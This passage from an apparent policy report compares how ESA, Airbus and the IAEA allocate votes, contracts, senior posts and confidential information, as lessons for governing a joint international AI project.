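A member that dislikes a programme can therefore leave it to others. The final figures in ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) show how often governments do this. The United Kingdom is paying nothing towards a billion-euro programme to support the Ariane 6 rocket. France and Germany have stayed out of Moonlight, the lunar communications and navigation programme. Italy, whose industry builds the Vega rocket, has put nothing into the European Launcher Challenge, which supports new commercial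 rockets. If every member had to pay for every programme, each of these governments would have had a reason to oppose the programme in the Council.

The need to raise money also restrains managers. In Bremen Josef Aschbacher, the director-general, asked for €3.77 billion for human and robotic exploration. Governments pledged €2.98 billion, cutting the plan by a fifth without any member having to vote against it. The Launcher Challenge attracted about €900 million, twice what ESA had expected, as European Spaceflight reported in *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025). A director-general can also use the system to bypass reluctant members, since a project needs only 12 votes and a few governments willing to pay.

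### Who controls an optional programme

Votes are less equal within an optional programme. Under Annex III of the Convention, starting a new phase requires the approval of two thirds of the participating states, which must together provide at least two thirds of the contributions. A government that pays more than a third of the contributions can therefore block a new phase alone.

The 2025 figures show that such blocking positions are common.

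| Programme | Total pledged | Largest payers | Can one payer block a new phase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 6 support | €1,021m | France 53% | Yes, France |
| Launcher Challenge | €902m | Germany 40% | Yes, Germany |
| Moonlight | €305m | Italy 55%, UK 36% | Yes, either of them |
| Exploration | €2,976m | Germany 30%, Italy 28% | No |
| Future Earth observation | €1,800m | Germany 31%, Italy 19% | No |

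In Moonlight, Italy and the United Kingdom provide 91 per cent of the money, and the other seven participants provide the rest. Neither country can proceed without the other, and together they still need four of the seven smaller participants to start a new phase. Spain is providing all €325 million for ESCA+, an Earth-observation component, so ESA is in effect managing a Spanish project.

If a phase is blocked, Annex III lets the states that want to continue make their own arrangements to do so, without the objector or its money. The block is therefore weaker than the vetoes at ITER, at least when the objector provides 35 per cent of the funding. But if France left the Ariane programme, the others would have to replace more than half the funding.

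Participants may withdraw because of rising costs only if the overrun exceeds 20 per cent, not counting price inflation. If they have agreed to spend €500 million on a satellite, nobody may withdraw over a rise to €590 million (18 per cent), but anyone may at €610 million (22 per cent). A government that leaves must still pay its share of contracts already approved for the current phase, and the participants can agree unanimously at the start that anyone who leaves will pay its full share of the original cost. The 20 per cent threshold gives the project team time to solve ordinary problems, but it limits what managers can spend before they need to persuade the members again.

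Governments can also move their money to other programmes, with the participants' approval where the rules require it. In 2025 the United Kingdom moved almost €78 million out of TRUTHS, a climate satellite mission it had championed, mostly into ESA's main programme for Earth-observation research. The Czech Republic and Greece moved smaller sums out of the same mission. A programme that depends heavily on one government's support is at risk if that government changes its mind.

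EUMETSAT, the separate European organisation that runs weather satellites, limits the voting weight of large payers. According to EUMETSAT's *Basic Documents* (2026), a decision on carrying out an optional programme passes if its supporters provide at least two thirds of the money and make up at least a third of the participants that vote, but no state's weight can exceed 30 per cent, however much it pays. This cap is just below the third needed to block a decision, so no state can block one alone if the other states' weights rise to fill the remaining 70 per cent. ESA has no such cap. Its 25 per cent limit applies to what members have to pay, and a government can volunteer for much more, as France did in the Ariane programme.

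### Contracts in return for payment

Annex V of the Convention sets out the rules on geographical return. A member's return coefficient is its share of the contracts ESA awards among its members, divided by its share of the contributions. The ideal is 1. ESA gives more weight to contracts that involve more valuable technology, so that a country is not given only building work while others design the satellites.

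Suppose a member pays 5 per cent of the contributions. Its companies win a €25 million contract for a satellite instrument, which counts in full, and €20 million of construction work, which counts at a quarter of its value.

| | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite instrument | €25m | €25m |
| Construction work | €20m | €5m |
| This member's contracts | €45m | €30m |
| All ESA contracts | €1,000m | €800m |
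| This member's share of contracts | 4.5% | 3.75% |
| Return coefficient (share divided by 5%) | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The weights lower the member's coefficient from a level that seems fairly good to below 0.8, the lowest limit that Annex V allows the Council to set. ESA would have to move another €2 million of fully weighted work to the country to raise the coefficient to 0.8, or another €10 million to raise it to 1.

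ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and reviews them formally every three years. If a member's coefficient is below the limit at a review, the director-general must propose ways to correct the imbalance within a year, following the normal contract rules. If that fails, the director-general must make new proposals that put the member's return ahead of those rules.

That last step shows how geographical return can raise costs. If the best supplier of a part charges €20 million but its country already has a coefficient of 1.1, ESA has a reason to choose a weaker supplier that charges €24 million in a country with a coefficient of 0.75. ESA may also have to split a job among several firms and then pay someone to make the pieces fit. According to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"*, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European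 Central Bank, argued in a report for the European Union that this rigid allocation of contracts makes European rocket-building less efficient and stifles innovation. Critics point to the delays to Ariane 6, but these are weak evidence on their own because new rockets are often late under other systems too.

The case for the rule is mostly political. A finance minister in a small country can tell parliament that most of the money will come back as skilled work, and without that promise many small members would probably pay much less. The weighting also spreads know-how, so the project does not depend on one country's factories. Another provision of Annex V gives each member a narrow veto. ESA cannot exclude a company from bidding in a particular field on industrial policy grounds unless the company's home country agrees.

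European Spaceflight reports that the return is between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members over five years. Coefficients as Annex V defines them cannot all be below 1, because if one member gets less than its share of the contracts, another must get more. The figures are more plausibly minimums that ESA achieves for each member.

### What the equal vote conceals

Geographical return allocates work in proportion to each country's contribution, so a country that pays 23 per cent can expect about 23 per cent of the work, even though it has only 4 per cent of the votes. Over decades, its companies become the ones that can lead a large project. The director-general then has to consult them and their government before proposing anything ambitious. The rule also limits a dominant member, because it makes it hard for one country's companies to win nearly all the contracts. Even so, the largest contributors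 have more influence in ESA than their equal votes suggest.

Large payers may also receive benefits that are not in the Convention. Germany provided 23 per cent of the money in Bremen, and France and Italy about 16 per cent each, according to *ESA Council meeting at Ministerial level 2025 in Bremen* (2025) by DLR, Germany's space agency. DLR also reported Aschbacher's announcement that a German would be the first European astronaut to fly around the Moon. DLR did not link the flight to the money, but a director-general can offer a generous government this kind of benefit without asking the Council to change any voting rule.

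The European Union is not a member of ESA and has no vote in its Council, but it has influence because it supplies much of ESA's budget and can take its money elsewhere. It is supplying 23.4 per cent of the €8.26 billion budget for 2026 (Forrester, 2026, *ESA: 2026 Budget rises 7.6%*), about as large a share as Germany's in the Bremen pledges. In October 2026 the Council reviewed the EU's plans for its next budget and its proposed space law, and ESA stressed the need for a clear division of responsibilities between the two organisations (ESA, 2026).

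### Loosening the return rule

In December 2024 a team drawn from industry, member governments and ESA's staff told the Council that geographical return should be kept but simplified. It recommended keeping fewer separate accounts of the contracts each member state has received, and running broader programmes in which managers have more freedom to place contracts. De Selding notes in *ESA: GEO return is fundamental to us* that France has regularly criticised the rule. The criticism is understandable, since French companies would probably win more work in open competition.

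ESA has tried a bolder change in the Launcher Challenge. Normally governments pledge money first, and ESA then looks for work for their companies. Under the new approach, which ESA calls "fair contribution", the lead company picks the best suppliers wherever they are, and governments then adjust their payments to match where the contracts went. This should produce better teams, but a government may not want to pay more when its companies win more, and one whose companies lost has little reason to pay at all. De Selding reports in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some people in the industry doubt governments will accept the change.

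The 2025 subscriptions give the sceptics some support. Governments could assign their money to particular companies' rockets, and the three largest contributors chose which companies to back largely by nationality. Germany put 98 per cent of its €363 million into two German companies, France put all of its €179 million into the French company MaiaSpace, and Spain put all of its €169 million into the Spanish company PLD Space. The United Kingdom, which also had a company in the contest, left most of its €144 million unassigned. The lead companies may still be free to choose suppliers abroad.

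Ministers were due to vote on a revised return policy in Bremen. ESA's account of the meeting lists two resolutions, on Europe's future in space and on mandatory funding, but no new return rule. Amending Annex V would require unanimity, so any member that benefits from the 0.8 floor could block it. The Council can change the more detailed contract rules with 16 votes, so gradual reform is much easier than abolition.

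### Staff and senior posts

The Convention requires ESA to recruit staff on their qualifications, "taking into account an adequate distribution of posts among nationals of the Member States". Unlike ITER's treaty, which has similar wording, it does not link that distribution to contributions, so no member state can claim a particular number of posts, however much it contributes. As at ITER, staff may not take instructions from governments.

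The director-general appoints most staff. For senior managers, the director-general recommends a candidate and 16 of the 23 members must agree. The director-general also needs the Council's approval to dismiss a senior manager. According to ESA (2026), the Council appointed two directors in June 2026, one for finance and one for strategy and legal affairs. It approved two more in October.

Six of ESA's eight directors-general have come from France, Germany, Italy or the United Kingdom, all large contributors. The exceptions are Erik Quistgaard, a Dane, and Aschbacher, an Austrian. This pattern could have arisen without a deal, because the countries that pay most also have the most people with experience of running space programmes. Still, large members could easily share out the directorates informally. Delegations can promise to support one another's candidates before the Council meets,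 and a director-general who needs money from Germany, France and Italy has good reason to recommend people those governments like.

### Who sees the inventions and data

A member that stays out of a programme gives up its vote on it and an equal claim to the information it produces. Under Article III of the Convention, ESA must secure suitable rights to the inventions and technical data that its contractors produce, and pass that information to the states taking part in the programme. But if ESA itself owns an invention, it must disclose it to every member, and members and their companies may use it free of charge for their own purposes.

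Scientific results become public after the researchers responsible for the experiment have had a chance to use them. Members do not have to share information they obtained outside ESA if doing so would harm their security or break an agreement with someone else. The Council adopts, by a two-thirds majority, rules on transferring ESA technology outside the members' territories. A government that withdraws from a programme keeps the rights it acquired before leaving but gets none in what the others develop later.

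These distinctions would be harder to enforce for an AI model than for a satellite design. A joint AI project with optional programmes would have to decide whether members that had not paid for a model could use it, and how to stop them if they already had the weights.

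## Airbus: from a partnership of national firms to a single company

Airbus, the model behind proposals for an "Airbus for AI", began as a partnership of French and West German aircraft makers. Spanish and British firms joined later, and in 2001 the partnership became a single company. Until then, the partners both owned the project and built its aircraft. Each of the largest partners could veto a new aircraft, but none could easily stop one already under way. This helped Airbus survive years of poor sales, but its central managers never had reliable figures for what the aircraft cost to build.

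### How the governments gave up most decisions

The project started under close government control. In September 1967, French, British and German ministers agreed to fund the design of a large short-haul airliner and divided the work themselves. Sud Aviation of France, which led the project, and Hawker Siddeley of Britain would each do 37.5 per cent of the airframe work, and Deutsche Airbus, a joint company of German manufacturers, would do 25 per cent. Rolls-Royce would do three quarters of the engine work.

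In *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), a history from the French military research institute IRSEM, Georges Ville describes what followed. Ville, a French government engineer who later became Airbus's finance director, is openly partisan, especially about the British, but he knew the rules well because he had helped to write them. France and Britain had equal shares, so each sought German support, which could settle a dispute. Meanwhile, the design grew until only one planned engine, from Rolls-Royce, was powerful enough for it. The British supplier could therefore hold up the whole project, although no voting rule gave it that power.

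In mid-1968 Roger Béteille, the Sud Aviation engineer who coordinated the design, set a small team to work on a smaller aircraft that could use engines already in development for American airliners. He did not tell most of the partners because, according to IRSEM, he did not want to give the project's many doubters an excuse to end it. The chairmen of the other manufacturers saw the new design in November, and the governments saw it in December. It became the A300B, the first Airbus. Béteille's undisclosed work came close to what Hawkins and colleagues call agency slack, and it probably saved the project.

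Britain withdrew in April 1969. Its government doubted that it would see an early return on an investment of about £60 million, according to Max Kingsley-Jones in the trade magazine *Flight International*. France and Germany signed an agreement without Britain on 29 May. Their negotiators had settled the text in three meetings that month to finish before the first round of the French presidential election on 1 June. Ville thinks the hurry helped, because German officials with more time would have found that several clauses broke German audit rules.

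Under the agreement, the two governments kept the right to approve the choice of engine and the contracts for series production. They left the design, the other suppliers, the division of work and the financial management to the firms. They also lent the firms the full estimated cost of development, 2,050 million francs, which the firms would repay from sales. The negotiators struck out a draft clause on geographical return. If other countries joined, France and Germany would keep equal shares. The agreement had no withdrawal procedure.

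Even the few decisions the governments kept caused trouble. For the A300, Airbus wanted General Electric engines, French government specialists favoured Pratt & Whitney, and the Germans favoured Rolls-Royce. The governments eventually approved General Electric as the standard engine and Rolls-Royce as an alternative, but Airbus never fitted the Rolls-Royce engine to the A300.

The firms still had to create a joint body to run the project. They chose a *groupement d'intérêt économique* (GIE), a French form of partnership that needs no capital and whose members can write most of its rules but are each liable for all its debts. Some managers at Aérospatiale, the successor to Sud Aviation, resented losing the lead and delayed the partnership's creation. In November 1970 the governments' executive committee decided to stop all payments from January until the partnership existed. The firms founded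 Airbus Industrie on 18 December.

### Shares, votes and posts

Because of the equality clause, each new partner took half of its share from France and half from Germany, which is why the partners' later shares are odd-looking numbers.

| From | France | Germany | Britain | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| June 1972 | 47.9% | 47.9% | – | 4.2% |
| January 1979 | 37.9% | 37.9% | 20% | 4.2% |

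Spain's share came from a promise to buy aircraft. Iberia, its national airline, was to order 30 of the 360 aircraft Airbus planned to build, and Spain's share was set at half that proportion, or 4.2 per cent. Iberia cancelled its order in 1974 and did not order again until 1977, but the Spanish manufacturer, CASA, kept its share and its vote.

A firm could also do much of the work without having a vote. Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor after the British government left. It built the wings and, according to Kingsley-Jones, had about 20 per cent of the production work, but it had no say in the partnership until its successor, British Aerospace, joined in 1979.

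An assembly of the partners appointed the managing director and approved the accounts. The managing director could take technical, industrial, commercial and financial decisions within agreed limits without asking the partners. A supervisory board checked whether the managing director was staying within those limits. It at first had five members each from France and Germany, and later also had one from Spain.

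When Britain joined, the partners raised the majority needed for the board's major decisions from 75 per cent to more than 80 per cent, according to the British government's description of the deal in Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament. If votes followed shares, as these percentages imply, the change gave Britain a veto, where its vote would otherwise have made no difference. France and Germany together held 75.8 per cent, enough to pass any major decision under the old rule. Even with Spain, they held exactly 80 per cent, just short of the new threshold.

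The Banzhaf index of voting power shows the effect. The last row of the table uses the 60 per cent threshold that the partners adopted in 1989 for a new executive board.

| Rule, applied to the 1979 shares | France | Germany | Britain | Spain | Winning combinations, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| More than 80% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 2 |
| 60% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 6 |

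France and Germany delayed Britain's veto on one set of decisions. According to Hansard, the 75 per cent rule would continue until August 1981 at the latest for decisions on developing the existing A300 where it competed with aircraft that had British engines. France and Germany presumably feared that Britain would use a veto to protect Rolls-Royce. They offered to give Britain its full voting rights immediately if British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy from Airbus.

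By the late 1990s people in the industry described the rule for major programme decisions as unanimity, which in practice differed little from a rule that let any partner except Spain block a decision. Moxon reported that Noël Forgeard, the managing director, told French journalists in 1998 that he wanted a two-thirds majority instead. With the existing shares, France and Germany could then have made every major decision between them, and Britain's 20 per cent share would again have given it no voting power.

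The partners balanced the senior posts as well as the shares. Two of the first four directors came from Aérospatiale and two from Deutsche Airbus. A Frenchman always ran the partnership, while the supervisory board had German chairmen. This balance sometimes left posts unfilled. In 1974 Béteille and the German partner each had a candidate for technical director, and neither gave way. Béteille did the job himself, on top of his work as general manager, until his candidate withdrew in 1976 because of ill health.

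In January 1974 the supervisory board allowed the managing director to propose a management team that would answer to him. The staff had at first all come from the partners, but by then Airbus had also hired some people directly. But the partners still controlled the centre's resources, and Ville compares the partnership to a child who has to give orders to its parents. When managers asked for larger offices in 1979, they waited two years for permission.

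### "Unanimous to stop us"

*G.I.E. Airbus Industrie*, a company history on Encyclopedia.com, quotes an unnamed official who credited the partnership's success to its decision rules. Joint projects such as Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, needed unanimous agreement to do anything, but the Airbus partners, the official said, "all had to be unanimous to stop us". The entry gives no place or date for the remark.

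The remark is only half right about Airbus. France and Germany could each block the launch of a new aircraft, and after 1979 Britain usually could too. Once development had begun, a partner that changed its mind was in a much weaker position. The 1969 agreement gave it no way to withdraw, and dissolving a GIE was so complicated that IRSEM calls it practically impossible. If cancelling an aircraft also counted as a major decision, it needed more than 80 per cent of the votes, so France, Germany or Britain could each block the cancellation alone.

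The official was also wrong to suggest that Concorde was easier to stop. In 1974 the British government wanted to cancel it and was willing to bear the cost, but France refused and Britain reluctantly agreed to continue, as Sakade recounts in *The Kyoto Economic Review*. The two projects differed instead in how routine decisions were made. Concorde's two governments had to agree on the choice of equipment, for example, whereas Airbus's managers only had to inform the governments' agency before choosing it.

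A member with a veto can force the default, meaning whatever happens if the members fail to agree. Suppose that work on an aircraft stops each year unless the partners approve a new budget. A partner that wants to end the project can do so by voting no. Now suppose that, with the same voting rule and shares, work continues until the partners vote to end it. The partner that wants to end the project then has to win over all the others whose votes are needed, and any one of them that is committed to the project can block the attempt.

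This default mattered most in the mid-1970s. Airbus won only one order in eighteen months, and by the end of 1976 it expected to have 16 unsold aircraft. Ville believes the partnership survived many calls for its closure partly because it was hard to dissolve. A default to continue suits a project whose members may give up too soon, but it is dangerous when the product may prove harmful, because one enthusiastic member can keep the others from stopping the project.

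Managers could also take advantage of the default by starting things without approval. In 1969 Felix Kracht, who organised production, ordered a huge cargo plane from a nearly bankrupt American company for $17 million to carry fuselages and wings between factories. He had no authority to spend that much, and the partners reproached him, but the aircraft became central to how Airbus built its airliners. Thirty years later Forgeard launched a 100-seat airliner, the A318, before the supervisory board had approved it. Doyle reported in *Flight International* that Airbus described the launch as a full commitment to customers. Aérospatiale, unhappy with how much it would have to invest, had to argue over the division of work after the announcement.

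The default was weaker against a partner that controlled a factory. Airbus made each part in only one place, so a partner could slow every aircraft by slowing its own production, and no rule on withdrawal could prevent that. In 1977, Ville writes, the German side cut its production rate without the others' agreement.

The governments reinforced the partnership by making it harder to support a competitor. In the *Arrangements Concerning the Airbus A 330 / A 340 Programme (1995)*, France, Germany, Britain, Spain and Belgium promised not to help their manufacturers take part in rival aircraft programmes unless all five agreed. If a manufacturer failed to do its share of the work, its government remained liable to the others up to a set limit. These clauses reduced what Stone calls structural power.

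Formal approval sometimes came too late to affect the programme. Belgian ministers agreed in July 1984 to take part in the A320, but the governments did not sign their agreement on it until 1991. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp houdende goedkeuring van de Overeenkomst betreffende het Airbus A 320 programma* (1993), the bill to approve the agreement, noted that series production was already under way.

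### Owners who were also suppliers

Each partner wanted the partnership to make money, but it also wanted a good price for the parts it supplied, and these interests often conflicted. If Deutsche Airbus found a way to make a fuselage for $1 million less and kept it secret, the price would stay the same and it would keep the whole saving. If the partnership learned of the saving and lowered the price by $1 million, Deutsche Airbus would get back only its 37.9 per cent share of the extra profit, or $379,000. British Aerospace, with a 20 per cent share, would get back only $200,000 if it disclosed the same saving on the wings. Every partner therefore had a reason to hide its costs from the partnership, and the partners with the smallest shares had the strongest reason.

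The partners kept their figures to themselves. *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie* quotes a Boeing executive as saying that they "aren't just hiding numbers; they don't know them". Boeing had reason to disparage a competitor, but people inside Airbus had similar complaints. Ian Massey, Airbus's financial controller, recalled telling the partners in the 1990s: "I don't care what your costs are, but cut them by 25%." This suggests that he did not know the costs well enough to say which ones to cut.

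France's national audit office asked several times to examine Airbus, but officials refused because Aérospatiale did not own more than half of it. Ville suspects they also feared setting a precedent that would let German auditors in. The governments had an agency to monitor the project, but French civil servants staffed it. Ville ran much of its work while also managing the programme for the French government. When the agency recommended General Electric's engine, his superior at the ministry attached a note restating the French preference for Pratt & Whitney. The other governments therefore relied on officials who also worked for the French government for much of their information.

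A fall in the dollar in the late 1980s made the secrecy much more expensive. Airbus sold its aircraft in dollars but paid most of its costs in European currencies, so its losses grew with every sale. Four businessmen, one from each partner country, warned the governments in 1988 that Airbus might not survive without radical reform. In 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4-Nation Concern Restructures Management*, the partners cut the supervisory board from 17 members to five, set up the executive board with its 60 per cent threshold and appointed Robert Smith, a Briton, as finance director.

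The newspaper calls Smith the first finance director, although Ville had run Airbus's finances from 1974 to 1986. Smith's authority to inspect the partners' books was new, but it covered only their Airbus work. He could share his findings only with the company concerned and the chairman of the supervisory board. He could not share them with the managing director, who had to set prices and plan new aircraft.

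### The move to a single company

By the mid-1990s the British and German governments wanted Airbus to become an ordinary company whose managers could cut costs without asking each partner. The Independent reported that Germany had threatened to withhold subsidies for the next aircraft unless Airbus began to reorganise, while France resisted. Aérospatiale later accepted the idea, and the partners agreed to negotiate. They then had to value each partner's factories, which was difficult because they had kept their costs secret for decades.

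The attempt had failed by 1998. According to Kingsley-Jones, insiders mainly blamed French fears that British Aerospace and Germany's DaimlerChrysler would merge and leave Aérospatiale in a weak position. A deal became easier after Aérospatiale and CASA passed from state ownership into largely private hands and, in 2000, merged with DaimlerChrysler's aerospace business to form the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS). Only two owners then had to agree, EADS and BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace.

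Hidden costs were one reason for the change, but Airbus also wanted to build the A380, a 555-seat airliner that would cost about $11 billion to develop. Massey said Airbus could not build it under the old structure, which did not show real costs or the profit on each type of aircraft. In 2001 the partners transferred their Airbus factories to a new company, in which EADS held 80 per cent of the shares and BAE 20 per cent.

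BAE's 20 per cent stake no longer gave it a general veto. Ripley reported that Philippe Camus, soon to be one of EADS's two chief executives, said of Airbus, "We shall have control." According to Doyle, BAE instead negotiated vetoes on certain key questions and a binding contract to remain the designer and producer of Airbus wings. The contract protected BAE's work better than a vote would have, but gave it little influence over the rest of the company. In 2006 BAE's shareholders voted to sell the stake to EADS for €2.75 billion.

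### Parity at EADS and the A380

EADS extended the Franco-German balance to the top of the company. French and German shareholders each held 30 per cent, and the company had two chairmen and two chief executives, with one French and one German in each post. The state and the media group Lagardère held the French stake, and DaimlerChrysler held most of the German stake.

In 2006 this arrangement came under severe strain. Airbus's designers in Hamburg used an older version of the design software than their colleagues in Toulouse, and electrical wiring bundles from Hamburg did not fit at the final assembly line. Workers had to refit wiring by hand, and Airbus repeatedly postponed deliveries. Forgeard, by then one of EADS's chief executives, resigned in July 2006 along with Gustav Humbert, the head of Airbus.

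A year later the main shareholders and the French and German governments agreed to have one chairman and one chief executive instead of two of each. Louis Gallois, a Frenchman, became chief executive, Rüdiger Grube, a German, became chairman, and Tom Enders, another German, took over Airbus. The two countries still divided the top jobs between them. Four independent directors also joined the board of eleven.

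Many critics blamed national parity for the crisis. Their argument was plausible, because the French and German factories still used different working methods five years after joining the same company. Managers in Toulouse would have found it hard to force a change on the Hamburg plant when each country guarded its own plants. It was also unclear who should step in when the first warnings appeared, because the company had two chief executives backed by different shareholders.

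Other evidence suggests that parity was not the main cause. The early partnership was at least as divided by nationality, yet according to IRSEM it developed the A300B on time and within its budget. Boeing had a single chief executive and no need to balance two countries, but it delivered its first 787 more than three years late, partly because of problems with suppliers' parts. Large new airliners are hard to build however the company is governed. Parity probably did more to delay finding and fixing the wiring problem than to cause it.

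It is also unclear whether EADS could have existed without parity. Bodo Uebber, who chaired the company in 2010, told FlightGlobal, "With an imbalance, we would not have succeeded." He represented one of the shareholders that benefited from parity, but the collapse of the earlier talks supports his claim, because France had backed away when it feared becoming the weaker partner.

### The end of government vetoes

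The governments gave up most of their control after a proposed merger between EADS and BAE failed in 2012. Under the deal that followed, France and Germany would each control 12 per cent of the votes and Spain about 4 per cent, according to City A.M.'s *Shareholders clinch deal on EADS structure*. Shareholders approved the new structure in March 2013. It ended the three countries' power to choose directors and the pact that had given them vetoes over strategic decisions. Australian Aviation's *EADS approves corporate overhaul* (2013) quotes Enders, by then the chief executive, as saying that a board of 12 people from six countries could now decide on mergers and alliances without government interference.

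New company articles also barred any single shareholder from holding more than 15 per cent. The limit protects Airbus from a new dominant owner, but governments can still have considerable influence when shareholders vote at meetings. If the owners of 70 per cent of the shares vote, the three governments' combined 28 per cent amounts to 40 per cent of the votes cast. France and Germany kept separate security agreements covering sensitive military work.

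EADS later took the name Airbus. Airbus's published board rules require directors to act in the interest of the company and its stakeholders, and most decisions need only a simple majority.

| Simple majority | Qualified majority |
|---|---|
| Strategy, business plan and annual budget | Appointing or removing the chairman or chief executive |
| Appointing other top executives, whom the chief executive proposes | Moving the headquarters |
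| Investments and programmes above €300 million | Investments and programmes above €800 million |
| Location of important new factories | Starting or ending strategic alliances |

The chief executive may not complete any of these transactions without the board's approval, so a launch like that of the A318 would now break the rules if it cost more than €300 million. Ten directors must be present or represented for a decision that needs a qualified majority, so three directors on a board of 12 could block one by staying away. The board could then call a second meeting, where eight directors would be enough and five would have to stay away to block the decision again.

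## The IAEA secretariat: international staff, donated experts and confidential information

The IAEA is best known for safeguards, the inspections and measurements it uses to check that governments are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It does not build anything jointly for its members. In 2022 it applied safeguards at more than 1,300 sites in 188 countries, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency.

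IAEA members want judgements about one another that they can trust, which is difficult if they suspect that the staff work for a rival. The staff also learn things that governments would never choose to show a foreign power, such as the layout of a uranium enrichment plant. The IAEA therefore has long experience with the problems of employing specialists from competing countries and keeping them from taking secrets home, both of which a joint AI project would share.

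### One vote each on a board of 35

All 180 IAEA members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions. Article VI of the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, requires the outgoing Board to pick the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has none of the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 by regional quota for two-year terms, and a country cannot hold the same kind of elected seat twice in a row.

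The formula gives the leading nuclear powers a lasting place on the Board without naming them in the treaty. GAO describes the United States as a de facto permanent member. But each of the Board's 35 members has one vote and none has a veto, so the United States has only one vote even though it pays a quarter of the regular budget.

| Decision by the Board | Share of votes cast | Votes needed if all 35 vote |
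|---|---|---|
| Most questions, including whether a state has broken its safeguards obligations | More than half | 18 |
| Size of the budget | Two thirds | 24 |
| Choice of director-general | Two thirds | 24 |

At least 24 Board members must attend, and abstentions do not count as votes. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against but could not block the resolution, although each has a veto in the United Nations Security Council.

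The Board appoints the director-general for four years, with the General Conference's approval. In July 2009 the Board chose Yukiya Amano of Japan over Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa by the required two thirds of votes cast (IAEA, 2009). A confidential cable later published by WikiLeaks, the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG: Amano Sketches Ambitious Transition Agenda* (2009), describes Amano's lunch with American diplomats a week after the vote. He thanked them for their support, especially their influence on Argentina, which had abstained in the fifth round. One abstention lowers the number of votes needed from 24 to 23, so it can let a candidate win without gaining a vote.

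The Statute does not limit how many terms a director-general may serve. Sigvard Eklund held the post for twenty years, from 1961 to 1981, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Amano promised during his campaign not to seek a third term, but he began one in December 2017. Article VII places the director-general under the Board's control but sets out no procedure for dismissal. The Board's clearest sanction is therefore to refuse another term, which takes 12 members if all 35 vote, whereas at ITER a single member can refuse.

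### Merit first, then money and geography

Article VII makes efficiency, technical competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring. Subject to that, the director-general must give due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. As at ITER, staff may not take outside instructions, and members may not try to influence them.

The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counts 1,136 people in professional and higher posts on 1 June 2025. Another 199 posts were vacant, partly because a tight budget had delayed recruitment. Of the 180 member states, 72 had no nationals in these posts. The table compares the figures for the larger national groups with those in the 2021 report of the same title.

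| Nationality | Staff, 2021 | Staff, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Directors and above, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 122 | 98 | 8.6% | 9 |
| France | 78 | 69 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Austria | 58 | 62 | 5.5% | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 61 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Russia | 49 | 44 | 3.9% | 2 |
| Italy | 41 | 44 | 3.9% | 1 |
| China | 30 | 39 | 3.4% | 4 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 2.6% | 5 |
| Japan | 15 | 21 | 1.8% | 2 |
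| All nationalities | 1,215 | 1,136 | 100% | 56 |

Americans hold 16 per cent of the posts at director level and above, nearly twice their share of all listed staff. Eighty-eight per cent of the staff are in grades P3 to P5, which run from experienced specialist to section head.

To judge under-representation, the secretariat compares each region's staff with its share of contributions to the regular budget. By this measure, North America was 31 people short in 2025, up from 2 in 2021, and the Far East was 52 short. The secretariat evidently uses a formula that allocates far fewer staff per dollar than a simple proportion would, but the 2025 report does not set it out. Under a simple proportion, the United States would be due a quarter of the 1,136 posts, or about 285, and would alone be almost 190 short.

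Regional counts also hide differences between neighbours. Western Europe is not on the list of under-represented regions, yet Germany has fewer than half as many staff as France. Austria's large number is easier to explain, because the agency is based in Vienna.

The figures leave out more than half the workforce, which NTI puts at about 2,560 people. They exclude clerical and support staff and everyone whose salary comes from voluntary contributions, including the experts whom members donate. They also do not show who works in which department, so a government cannot use them to work out how many Americans or Russians handle safeguards data. These are serious gaps for anyone worried about influence. A safeguards analyst may learn far more that interests a foreign ministry than an accountant of the same nationality.

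The most valuable posts are those of the six deputy directors-general, who run the departments. At ESA the Council must agree to senior appointments, but the IAEA's Statute leaves them to the director-general, and states bargain over them in private. At the lunch in July 2009, Amano told the Americans that Russia insisted on keeping the deputy post for nuclear energy. He urged them to keep the management post, warning that if they gave it up they would never get it back. The management department handles the budget, recruitment, procurement and information technology. NTI's more recent list has a Russian, Mikhail Chudakov, in charge of nuclear energy and an American, Margaret Doane, in charge of management. Reserving posts need not break the merit rule, since both countries have plenty of competent candidates, but it limits the competition for each post to one nationality.

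Most professional staff also know they will have to leave. *職員* ("Staff"), a guide from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, explains that the normal term is three years for a first contract and seven years in total. The limit is meant to bring in recent knowledge and let people take their skills home. Rotation makes it harder for a group of managers to entrench itself, but a specialist who expects to return to a national laboratory has a reason not to annoy the government that funds it.

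### Experts whom members pay for

A cost-free expert works for the IAEA while a member pays all or part of the cost. This lets the agency use people with rare skills whom it cannot afford to employ. The IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), a brochure for governments, describes three types.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The donor funds the IAEA, which pays the expert | The donor pays the expert directly | The donor and the IAEA share the cost |
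| Legal position | Member of staff, under the staff rules | Contractor | Contractor |
| Longest service | Seven years | Three years | Three years |
| May see Safeguards Confidential material | Yes, if the work requires it | No | No |

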